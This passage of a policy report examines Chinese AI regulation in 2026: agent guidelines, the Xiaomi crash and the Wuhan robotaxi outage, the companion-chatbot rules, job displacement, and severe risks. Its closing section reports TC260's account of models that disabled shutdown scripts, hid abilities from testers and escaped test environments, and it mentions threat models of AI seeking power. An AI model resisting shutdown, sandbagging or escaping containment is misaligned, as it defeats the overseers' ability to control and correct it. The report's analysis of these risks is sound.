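The guidelines of 8 May were China's first national policy devoted to AI agents. The CAC, NDRC and MIIT presented them as a way to carry out AI+, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation.

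The three agencies want developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users should always know what the agent is doing and have the final say. An agent could then sort messages by itself, for example, but would have to ask before deleting them.

Supervision depends on the field of use. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where agents are allowed and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, regulators rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules.

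That division fits OpenClaw badly. Its most common uses, managing email and documents, are office work and so fall under the lighter rules, yet the March warnings were largely about office computers. The damage an agent can do depends at least as much on its permissions as on the field it is used in. An office assistant with full control of a computer may be more dangerous than a hospital agent that can only read an appointment list.

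Later measures were mostly voluntary too. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on personal data and agents involving Baidu and other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader pact. Its eight commitments cover security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

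The courts offer some protection after harm occurs. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a Supreme People's Court opinion requires a person harmed by AI software to show that the provider was at fault, but developers and providers owe greater care when the software is more autonomous. With OpenClaw, the fault could lie with Steinberger's code, the model, a plug-in, the cloud company or a paid installer, and a victim may struggle to find out which.

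### A quick correction, or protection for the state?

The dates support the view that the correction was quick. MIIT issued a warning before any district had drafted a subsidy, CNCERT responded to the drafts within days, and national guidelines followed two months later. That was far faster than the response to peer-to-peer lending. Even so, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told Bloomberg that adoption of agents was outpacing China's normally very fast regulators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

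But a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Central bodies reportedly barred only people who worked for the state or had close ties to it from using OpenClaw. There were good reasons to start with them. A bank or ministry holds records on millions of people, and an employer can control its own computers far more easily than a government can remove free software from private ones. A general ban would also have taken a useful tool from people willing to accept the risk.

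Those reasons do not apply to the cloud companies, because a few large firms supplied one-click installation and the authorities already regulated them. Requiring these firms to ship safe default settings would have protected many inexperienced users without banning anything. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the guidelines issued by CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China on 22 March covered cloud providers, but only with recommendations. The firms may have improved their settings voluntarily, and a hurried rule might have been a poor one. Still, the idea was available, since Wuxi had proposed such a requirement two weeks before the guidelines came out.

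The second reading therefore fits the record better. The central government informed everyone quickly and secured its own offices, but it left the public to rely on advice that many users could not follow. Local incentives explain the rush of similar drafts, but people were already queuing for OpenClaw before the districts offered any money, and they would have faced most of the same risks without that money.

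## Driver assistance and robotaxis

China regulates cars more strictly than chatbots or AI agents. In July 2026 it issued two mandatory safety standards, one for driver assistance and one for automated driving. Once they take effect, no manufacturer may sell a car that fails them, but neither had taken effect by early December. By then three people had died in a car with driver assistance, and about 100 driverless taxis had stopped in traffic on a single night.

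### Who is driving

Engineers grade driving automation by level. The three levels in these standards differ in who has to watch the road.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| Level 2, driver assistance | The driver, while the car helps with steering and speed |
| Level 3, conditional automation | The car in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over |
| Level 4, high automation | The car alone, within a set area or set conditions |

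Robotaxis are Level 4 cars. The largest Chinese service is Apollo Go, which belongs to the technology company Baidu.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the legislature published in August 2026, would write this distinction into national law. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the automated system had nothing to do with the violation. A car with only driver assistance would count as an ordinary car. This summary comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with help from language models.

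Far more people use driver assistance than robotaxis. About 63 percent of new passenger cars sold in the first seven months of 2025 had it (CariCarz, 2025). *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* reports a share of 70 percent for 2026 (Li, 2026). More than 30 percent of new cars in 2026 could also follow a navigation route with the driver supervising. The biggest robotaxi companies each run a little over 1,000 vehicles.

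Carmakers' advertising obscured the differences between levels of driving automation. CariCarz mentions terms such as "zero takeover", which suggest that the driver will never have to step in. A driver who believes that has little reason to keep watching the road.

### Cities as hosts

City governments decide where driverless cars may run. Companies usually move through stages: road tests, trial rides, then paid service. Under Xiamen's draft rules, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), the bureau that promotes local industry coordinates the process, the transport bureau manages the services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates.

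Cities compete to be the first to deploy new vehicle technology. Shanghai's working group on connected cars boasts in *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告* (2026) that the city leads the country, and lists its national firsts, such as trial passenger rides on smart buses. Wuhan, in central China, opened about 3,000 square kilometres to Apollo Go and became the service's largest fully driverless zone in the country. Longgang, the Shenzhen district that drafted subsidies for OpenClaw, adopted rules for driverless delivery and patrol vehicles in July 2026.

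A company can therefore take its cars to whichever city has the loosest requirements. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the southern city of Jiangmen allows one remote safety officer for every three cars, while Shanghai normally requires one per car but lets companies apply to use Jiangmen's ratio. But competition has not removed every safeguard. Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes.

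The central government is also pushing for expansion. In September 2026, nine agencies set a goal of large-scale use of automated cars by 2030. Unlike the AI+ document, their plan sets adoption and safety goals for the same products. The cars are meant to be much safer than human drivers.

### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province with navigation assistance switched on. By Xiaomi's account, the system detected an obstacle at roadworks, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier within roughly four seconds of the warning, and the driver and two passengers died.

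Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* attributes the crash to the driver's misuse of the system. The public also blamed exaggerated advertising, and both could have contributed. The law can hold the driver responsible, but a car at 116 kilometres an hour covers about 32 metres every second, so a late warning leaves a driver who has looked away very little time to look up, understand the danger and steer.

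MIIT acted within three weeks, telling carmakers in April not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and to stop using words such as "autonomous" for it. It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers, and to get approval before changing the driving software of cars already sold. MIIT could move quickly because a carmaker needs its approval to sell a new model.

The limit on updates matters because an update can change how thousands of cars behave overnight. A mandatory standard on software updates has since taken effect and has applied to new types of car since July 2026. It covers both the car and the company's procedures for managing updates. Chatbot providers, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether an update is important enough to need new tests.

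### The driver-assistance standard

The standard for Level 2 systems is GB 47955-2026. MIIT announced it on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Li, it sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. All three types have to meet rules on:

- how the system performs in Chinese road and traffic conditions
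- how it communicates with the driver
- what the manufacturer teaches buyers about it
- what data the car records
- how the manufacturer manages safety.

Testers will try the car on a track and on public roads, and check the manufacturer's documents.

The September 2025 draft was more specific about inattentive drivers. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* reports that the system would have to switch off for at least 30 minutes if a driver repeatedly let go of the wheel or looked away. This lockout would make it harder for drivers to rely on the system without paying attention. It would do less for an attentive driver whose car detects roadworks too late, so the track and road tests matter as much as the lockout.

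The standard also turns the limits on advertising into law, so marketing claims that breach them will be illegal from the day it takes effect, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026). Nearly 40 carmakers and technology companies helped write this standard and a second one, which covers automatic emergency braking and takes effect in January 2028.

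### The night of 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped on elevated roads and expressways, often in the fast lane. Early the next morning, the police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

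News reports disagree on the details, but most of the differences can be reconciled.

| | What reports gave | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped | From 80 to more than 100 | About 100 |
| Longest wait | From 30 minutes to two hours | Nearly two hours for a few passengers |
| Collisions | "At least three", or "several" | A few, without injuries |

The police did not give an exact number of cars in their statement. A traffic police officer said in a video that there were 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The lower figure of 80 to 100 comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary published 100 days after the outage.

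The waiting times probably differ because passengers had different experiences. One rider pressed the emergency button after about ten minutes, reached customer service within seconds and left through a door that opened normally. Others could not get help by pressing the button. The officer in the video said that some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step into heavy traffic, so "trapped" is a fair description even though they were not locked in.

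Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites a WIRED report of at least three accidents. Chinese reports also describe other cars rear-ending stopped taxis. Police said nobody was injured, which is consistent with these reports.

According to 数智研究社, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk" routine that stopped them where they were. Customer service told the rider who got out that there was a network fault, which fits this explanation. But the police called their finding preliminary, and Baidu has not confirmed a cause. A lost connection also doesn't explain why only about 100 cars stopped, when Baidu had several hundred in the city and perhaps more than 1,000.

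### One safe stop and a hundred

An automated car needs a way to respond when something goes wrong and nobody is at the wheel. Stopping is often the best choice for a single car on a city street, because the car can no longer hit anyone, other drivers can go round it, and staff can collect it. But stopping is a poor choice in the fast lane of an expressway, even for one car.

The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* that Chinese media drew two conclusions from the mass robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan. When many cars stop together, they block the roads that rescuers need, and there are too few staff to help everyone.

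Suppose *N* cars stop at once, the company has *c* rescue crews, and each crew needs *t* minutes per car. The last passenger waits about

*N* × *t* / *c*

In a hypothetical example, a company has 15 crews, and each crew needs 20 minutes per stopped car. If one car stops, its passenger waits 20 minutes, but if 100 cars stop, the last passenger waits more than two hours. A company with enough staff for an ordinary night could therefore leave people stranded for as long as some were in Wuhan. Remote safety officers can't help either if the connection they rely on has failed.

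The average number of breakdowns does not show how likely many cars are to stop at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops independently on one night in 1,000, an average of one car stops each night, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same night is about one in nine million. If the cars instead stop only when a shared cloud connection fails, and it fails on one night in 1,000, the average is still one car a night, but all 1,000 cars stop on the same night.

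A regulator who tests one car at a time would see the same failure rate in both fleets. To tell the fleets apart, the regulator has to identify what the cars share, such as a cloud platform, a map or a software version, and test what happens when it fails.

Similar problems had already occurred in Wuhan on a smaller scale. Several Apollo Go cars stalled and caused congestion there in July 2024, and Baidu suspended service the next month because of a map fault, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026).

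### The freeze and the return

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, MIIT and two other agencies met officials from cities with driverless cars and told them to review their own safety arrangements. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the authorities also stopped issuing permits, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze.

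The freeze stopped expansion but left existing services running elsewhere. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their cars were operating normally. The freeze gave officials time to check whether other companies' cars had the same weakness, though it may seem unfair to hold back companies that had not failed. Officials had paused permits once before, in late 2024, after protests over taxi drivers' jobs.

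The response seems to have depended more on the scale of the disruption than on the harm to any one person. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello trapped a pedestrian underneath it in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. FintecDaily reports that Hello's service there stopped, but mentions no national response. Nobody was injured in Wuhan, but the response affected every robotaxi company in China.

The national review ended in late June, and authorities gradually resumed issuing permits in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, which could test its cars in Shenzhen but not yet carry paying passengers without a safety driver, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). Shenzhen had meanwhile lowered its barriers to entry and begun to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis, so competition between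 cities had resumed within a month of the review's end.

Apollo Go restarted cautiously in Wuhan. Its cars reappeared on the streets in early July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could order them again in some suburban districts, away from the busiest central roads. Some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

### What Baidu has not disclosed

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish the investigation's findings and Baidu's corrections. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the failure or how it had fixed it. Without that information, passengers can't judge whether it could happen again, and other companies can't check their own cars for the same fault. Regulators may know more, since they approved the return to service.

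On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app to say that the technology was still being tested. The notice lists network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks but does nothing to reduce them. Under its terms, anyone who orders a ride accepts these risks.

In November, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said at an APEC event that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). Even if the company's claim is correct, a safety record based on injuries would not include the Wuhan outage.

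### The standard for automated driving

GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, when it will replace a recommended standard from 2024. Until then, cities rely mainly on their own rules and permits.

China's first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 autonomous driving systems requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). The standard also specifies when and how a car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. Regulators will assess how the manufacturer manages safety and read its safety file, and outside testers will then try the car on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

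The draft that MIIT published in June addressed the suspected cause of the Wuhan outage. Under the draft, a car would have to choose a reasonable course of action by itself if communications were unstable or remote help failed, according to 数智研究社. TechNode reports that the final standard also covers remote assistance, so this requirement probably survived in some form.

A car required to act without help when it loses its connection can either drive on to a lay-by or stop at once. Driving on gets it out of the way, but for a few minutes nobody can intervene if it makes a mistake. Stopping at once avoids that risk but can leave the car blocking traffic, as happened in Wuhan. The better choice depends on the road, so the standard will help most if testers cut the connection in many different places, including an expressway at night.

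### How long the binding rules took

| | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | Wuhan outage, March 2026 |
| Work on the standard before the incident | Drafting began in 2024 | Public consultation opened in February 2026 |
| From incident to publication | 15 months | 4 months |
| From incident to taking effect | 21 months | 15 months |

Regulators had started work on both standards before either incident, so the shorter delay after the second may not mean that they reacted faster. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* dates the start of the driver-assistance project to 2024. The automated-driving draft was already open for comment six weeks before the Wuhan outage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on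 safety requirements*. The incidents may still have sped up the work or made the rules stricter.

Both standards take effect well after the technology they cover came into use. By the time the driver-assistance standard takes effect, most new Chinese cars will have had such systems for well over a year. The robotaxi service Apollo Go began in August 2021, almost six years before the automated-driving standard will bind it. Regulators did address robotaxis at an earlier stage of adoption, because there were only a few thousand of them when the standard came out and cities could withdraw them overnight. Withdrawing driver assistance from millions of private cars would be much harder.

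### Waymo in the United States

The American robotaxi company Waymo had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and its cars stalled. Waymo explained publicly within days that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, which delayed cars across the fleet even though the connection to the staff had not failed.

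American states decide whether driverless cars may operate, so a state can restrict one company without stopping its rivals across the country. China's central agencies could slow the whole industry within weeks, which helps if every fleet shares a fault. But other companies could learn from Waymo's public explanation, whereas Baidu gave none.

### Why cars and not chatbots

China's main safety standard for chatbots, GB/T 45654, is still only recommended, though model filing gives it force in practice. The CAC began screening chatbots within months of their arrival, while driver assistance spread to most new cars before it had a binding standard of its own. But the chatbot tests mostly check for prohibited content rather than whether the product does its job safely, as the car tests do.

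Several things made binding rules easier to write for cars. MIIT already approved every new car model, so it could add requirements to that process. It could also build on existing recommended standards. Car crashes are also hard to hide, as the Wenzhou train collision was.

Testers can also judge a car's driving against a benchmark that most people understand, a competent and attentive driver. They could compare a medical chatbot with a competent doctor, but they would have to agree on what that doctor would say in thousands of cases. A chatbot that also writes poems and gives tax advice would need a different benchmark for each use.

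Carmakers also had a commercial reason to accept common rules. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted its first regulation covering automated driving systems in general. MIIT says the Chinese standard fully covers the core technical requirements of the UN's parallel global rules. A car that passes in China should therefore need fewer changes to pass elsewhere, which matters to Chinese robotaxi companies because they are expanding abroad. No comparable international rule exists for chatbots.

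Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because China made one chatbot standard mandatory, on labelling AI-generated content. That standard serves the CAC's long-standing concern with information. For cars, the ministry that could stop a sale was also responsible for road vehicles that could kill people. Medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, falls between the CAC, which controls the model's release, and the health authorities, which regulate doctors and hospitals.

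## AI companions and jobs

AI can also cause harm when it works as intended. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager may make them less willing to talk to other people, and software that designs good posters may put a designer out of work. More thorough testing for errors would not prevent either harm.

### Could the plan succeed too well?

Singer, who warned that AI+ could waste money if local governments fail to coordinate, sees a harder problem if the plan "succeeds too well". Rapid adoption could then disrupt society faster than even an adaptable authoritarian state can manage. The argument has three premises:

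- AI+ makes the technology spread faster than it otherwise would.
- Wider use brings more disruption.
- The government cannot adjust as quickly.

Singer's main example is students, who may choose a subject at 18 and find that AI has transformed it by the time they graduate at 22. If jobs for graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees disappear, the leadership faces a new threat to social stability.

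Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a corresponding rise in disruption. That is an assumption, and the relationship probably depends on how people use the technology. Driverless trucks may raise output equally at a mine that cannot find drivers and at one that dismisses them, but they cause far less disruption at the first.

Singer also accepts that problems with AI companions might emerge whatever the government did, whereas AI+ could greatly speed up changes in the labour market.

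### Companionship as policy and as risk

In its AI+ document, the State Council (2025) called for AI to provide "emotional comfort and companionship" and to support elder care and childcare. A month later, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI as risks (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

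People were already using AI companions before the State Council published its AI+ plan. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman who exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, starting about a year before the plan. Chinese media reports cited in Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* estimated that the market was worth 50 billion yuan in 2025 and could exceed 120 billion by 2027. Neither figure shows how much of the growth is due to the plan.

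The evidence of harm is suggestive. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 60 percent had used AI and more than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. A single survey cannot show whether chatbots cause children to withdraw or appeal to those who are already withdrawn. Just Security cites research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, so a rule that removes companions can also do harm.

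### The rules on human-like AI

The CAC published draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with the NDRC, MIIT and two other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

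Under the full text of the rules, a provider must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use
- end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave
- avoid designing the service to replace social contact or create dependence
- comfort users in severe distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a life is clearly in danger
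- refuse to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules requires it for all users.

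The agencies changed several of the draft's most demanding provisions.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
| A user brings up suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Training a model on users' conversations | Separate consent required | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
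| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Companions for older people | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |

Most of these changes reduce the burden on companies. Singer and Sheehan had expected the agencies to soften the consent rule, because almost all Chinese developers train their models on users' conversations. The change on suicide is easier to defend on safety grounds. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had pointed out that a stranger suddenly entering a private conversation could make a crisis worse. The final rules are stricter for minors.

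The rules also encourage companies to expand companion services for children and older people (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that both groups are more likely to become attached to AI. The agencies are promoting the technology among people they acknowledge need extra protection.

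### Checking for dependence

A provider has to assess its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office before launch, after a major technical change, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The office does a paper review of these reports each year and can inspect the provider. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing.

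Officials can test some of the duties by using the chatbot. They can chat for two hours and wait for the reminder, or say goodbye and see whether the chatbot tries to keep them talking. Dependence is much harder to check, because someone who chats for three hours a day may be neglecting their friends, or may be housebound and have nobody else to talk to. Just Security notes that the required assessment covers hours of use and crisis response but does not score dependence separately.

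Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that there are no numerical thresholds for deciding when a service is encouraging addiction or when a user's distress requires someone to step in. Such thresholds would matter because emergencies are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 1 million users are in danger on a given day. If software detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The provider would either alert the families of thousands of people who were in no danger or use a stricter threshold and miss more of the people in danger.

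The rules also identify vulnerable users mainly by age. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that regulators should consider a person's mental state as well. A severely depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old, but collecting health information on every user would create a privacy risk.

The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company can easily afford that. The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or stop the service is a stronger deterrent.

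### The withdrawal of July 2026

The biggest companies withdrew features before the authorities had to order them to. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, shut down their user-built characters on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that companies feared the cost of compliance and could not tell what counted as emotional interaction.

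The CAC had a draft ready four months after the AI+ document, and the final rules took effect within eleven months of it, which is evidence that the government can keep up. But the speed caused distress. Doubao gave its users twelve days' notice, and Fu reports that Li cried for days after losing her companion. People who had become dependent probably lost the most, and a longer transition could have let them reduce their use gradually.

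Companion services remained available after the withdrawal. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its AI character app. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" require age verification, according to Just Security, and a child can register with an adult's identity number.

Smaller apps responded unevenly. In spring 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily found companion apps with sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. Officials in Hangzhou later had one of them, EchoMe, withdrawn for correction. Another, MoMood, suspended its service and added an age check. A third still offered sexualised characters after the rules took effect, although it had begun to verify users' identities. If users of the large platforms move to apps like the third one, the rules could leave some of those users less protected than before.

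### The Wuhan drivers

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan showed the clearest public resistance to job losses from AI. Sheehan reports that their series of protests against Baidu's robotaxis drew national attention. Sheehan does not give the number of protesters or estimate their lost income, so the protests are better evidence of fear and anger than of unemployment.

China had only a few thousand robotaxis in mid-2026. If each replaced two drivers working in shifts, the direct loss would be several thousand jobs nationwide. The effect could still be serious in Wuhan, where many of the cars operated, and cheaper rides could reduce the income of drivers who kept working.

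The authorities could respond by withholding permits, as they did in late 2024 after protests over drivers' jobs.

### Replaced workers in court

Most employers don't need a permit to replace an office worker with software, but Chinese labour law limits how they can dismiss the worker. Companies lost three cases in which they argued that AI had changed their circumstances or made the worker's job unnecessary.

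| Case | Worker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, published December 2025 | Map data collector | Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful |
| Hangzhou, published April 2026 | Quality supervisor for AI output | Two courts ruled the dismissal unlawful |
| Guangzhou, published June 2026 | Graphic designer | The company had to pay 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 in severance |

The Hangzhou worker, surnamed Zhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month. When large language models took over the work, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan, then ended the contract when Zhou refused. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) explains that a "major change in the objective circumstances", usually something like a merger or relocation, can justify dismissal. The court decided that adopting AI did not qualify and that a 40 percent pay cut was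 not a reasonable offer.

These rulings make replacement more expensive without forbidding it. If software saved the Guangzhou company 10,000 yuan a month, the company would recover the extra 35,000 yuan in three and a half months. A worker also has to know their rights and be willing to sue. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, says the state lacks the capacity and interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026).

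The protection also covers only people who already have jobs. A company can stop hiring junior designers without dismissing anyone, and a graduate it never employed has no contract with it. The rulings therefore do little to protect the group that concerns Singer most.

### From one sentence to a jobs policy

The AI+ document contains one sentence on employment risk, and English translations differ on its meaning. In Sheehan's version, officials should assess the risk that AI poses to jobs, while in CSET's they should use AI to assess employment risk. Later policy supports Sheehan's reading. In July 2026, the human resources ministry and three other agencies called for a system to assess AI's effects on employment.

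On 23 October the General Office of the State Council (2026) issued fuller guidelines, with 18 tasks. It told officials to favour AI in dangerous jobs and those that lack workers, and to carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of adoption in labour-intensive industries, as translated in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The central government's AI policies rarely ask officials to consider slower adoption.

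The guidelines encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work. In fields where the state controls market entry, officials must assess a project's effect on jobs if it could be large. In other fields, they should do so according to local conditions. The General Office did not define a large effect or say that an unfavorable assessment could stop a project. It told departments to arrange support for the people affected.

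The same document calls for deeper implementation of AI+, so officials still face pressure to adopt, with no comparable measure of job losses.

### How many jobs have gone

The data on AI's effect on Chinese employment are weak. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June 2026, Michigan Public reports, but the economy was sluggish and the figure does not separate job losses caused by AI from others. The court cases show that companies do replace people with AI, but they don't show how often this happens.

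The effect on manufacturing still appears limited, since only about a tenth of larger manufacturers used large models to change how they worked in the first half of 2026. Office work could be changing faster. The General Office's call for more monitoring and research suggests that the government also lacks a good measure of the effect. A useful study would compare hiring before and after companies adopted AI, both in occupations that AI can largely perform and in similar occupations in the same cities that it cannot.

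Without such evidence, the claim that faster adoption is already putting many people out of work in China remains plausible but unproven.

### Ageing and new kinds of work

China is ageing, with 323 million people aged 60 or over, about 23 percent of the population. As workers retire, AI could replace them without putting anyone out of work, depending partly on how quickly it eliminates jobs. Suppose the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year and AI eliminates 5 percent of jobs. Retirement would roughly balance the loss if it took five years, but if it took two, retirement would offset only 2 percentage points and 3 percent of workers would need new jobs.

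The vacancies also have to suit the people looking for work. A dismissed programmer cannot easily take over from a retiring welder or care worker. The AI+ document favours using AI in jobs that lack workers, which would help, but companies also save money by automating jobs that many people want.

New occupations may absorb some of those who lose their jobs. Singer accepts that AI could create white-collar work that nobody can yet imagine, and the October guidelines promote jobs such as AI trainer and data labeller. But new jobs may not last long enough to support a career. Zhou was hired to check the output of AI models, which was itself a new kind of work, and AI took it over within about three years.

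### Who could slow adoption

The CAC can slow the adoption of AI companions, and it has done so. It was already concerned with protecting minors and controlling online content, and public chatbots need its clearance.

No agency has comparable power over jobs. The human resources ministry can defend workers' rights and support the unemployed, but a company does not need its approval to install software. The October guidelines make human resources and development-and-reform departments jointly responsible for coordinating the jobs policy. The NDRC, which has to spread AI through the economy, therefore also has to limit the resulting job losses.

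That may be an advantage, because mass unemployment would threaten the growth and stability that the NDRC wants from AI+. The NDRC could ask provinces to report job losses alongside new AI projects, and judge the provinces on both. For now, drivers can press a city to stop issuing robotaxi permits, but a designer whose employer buys an image generator can usually only sue after losing the job.

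## Severe risks and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

Severe risks are risks of very large-scale harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that people can no longer control. China made its trains and car batteries safer after accidents exposed their faults, but it might not get the chance to fix AI systems after a disaster of this kind.

AI+ is mainly a plan for using AI, but it could still affect these risks. It could lower them by drawing chips and engineers away from work on the most capable models. It could also raise them by giving AI agents access to many important systems, or by encouraging companies to publish powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run.

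### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that wrote the chatbot tests, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. It released version 2.0 in September 2025 with the cyber-response centre CNCERT. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. Three of them bear most directly on severe harm:

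- **Weapons.** Extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers should keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training.
- **Open-weight models.** A flaw in one model can spread to the products that others build on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious models. The only remedy is that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened".
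- **Loss of control.** People should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

These remedies have limits. Leaving weapons data out of training does less good if the model can look up the same material elsewhere, a danger the framework acknowledges. One-click control works when a developer runs the model on its own servers, but the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

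The first version, in 2024, had already raised the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). By then the danger was less hypothetical. The framework describes models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can predict and control.

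The new version is also blunter about open-weight models. Other people can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy. TC260 sees a different weakness in closed models, which outsiders struggle to audit. TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

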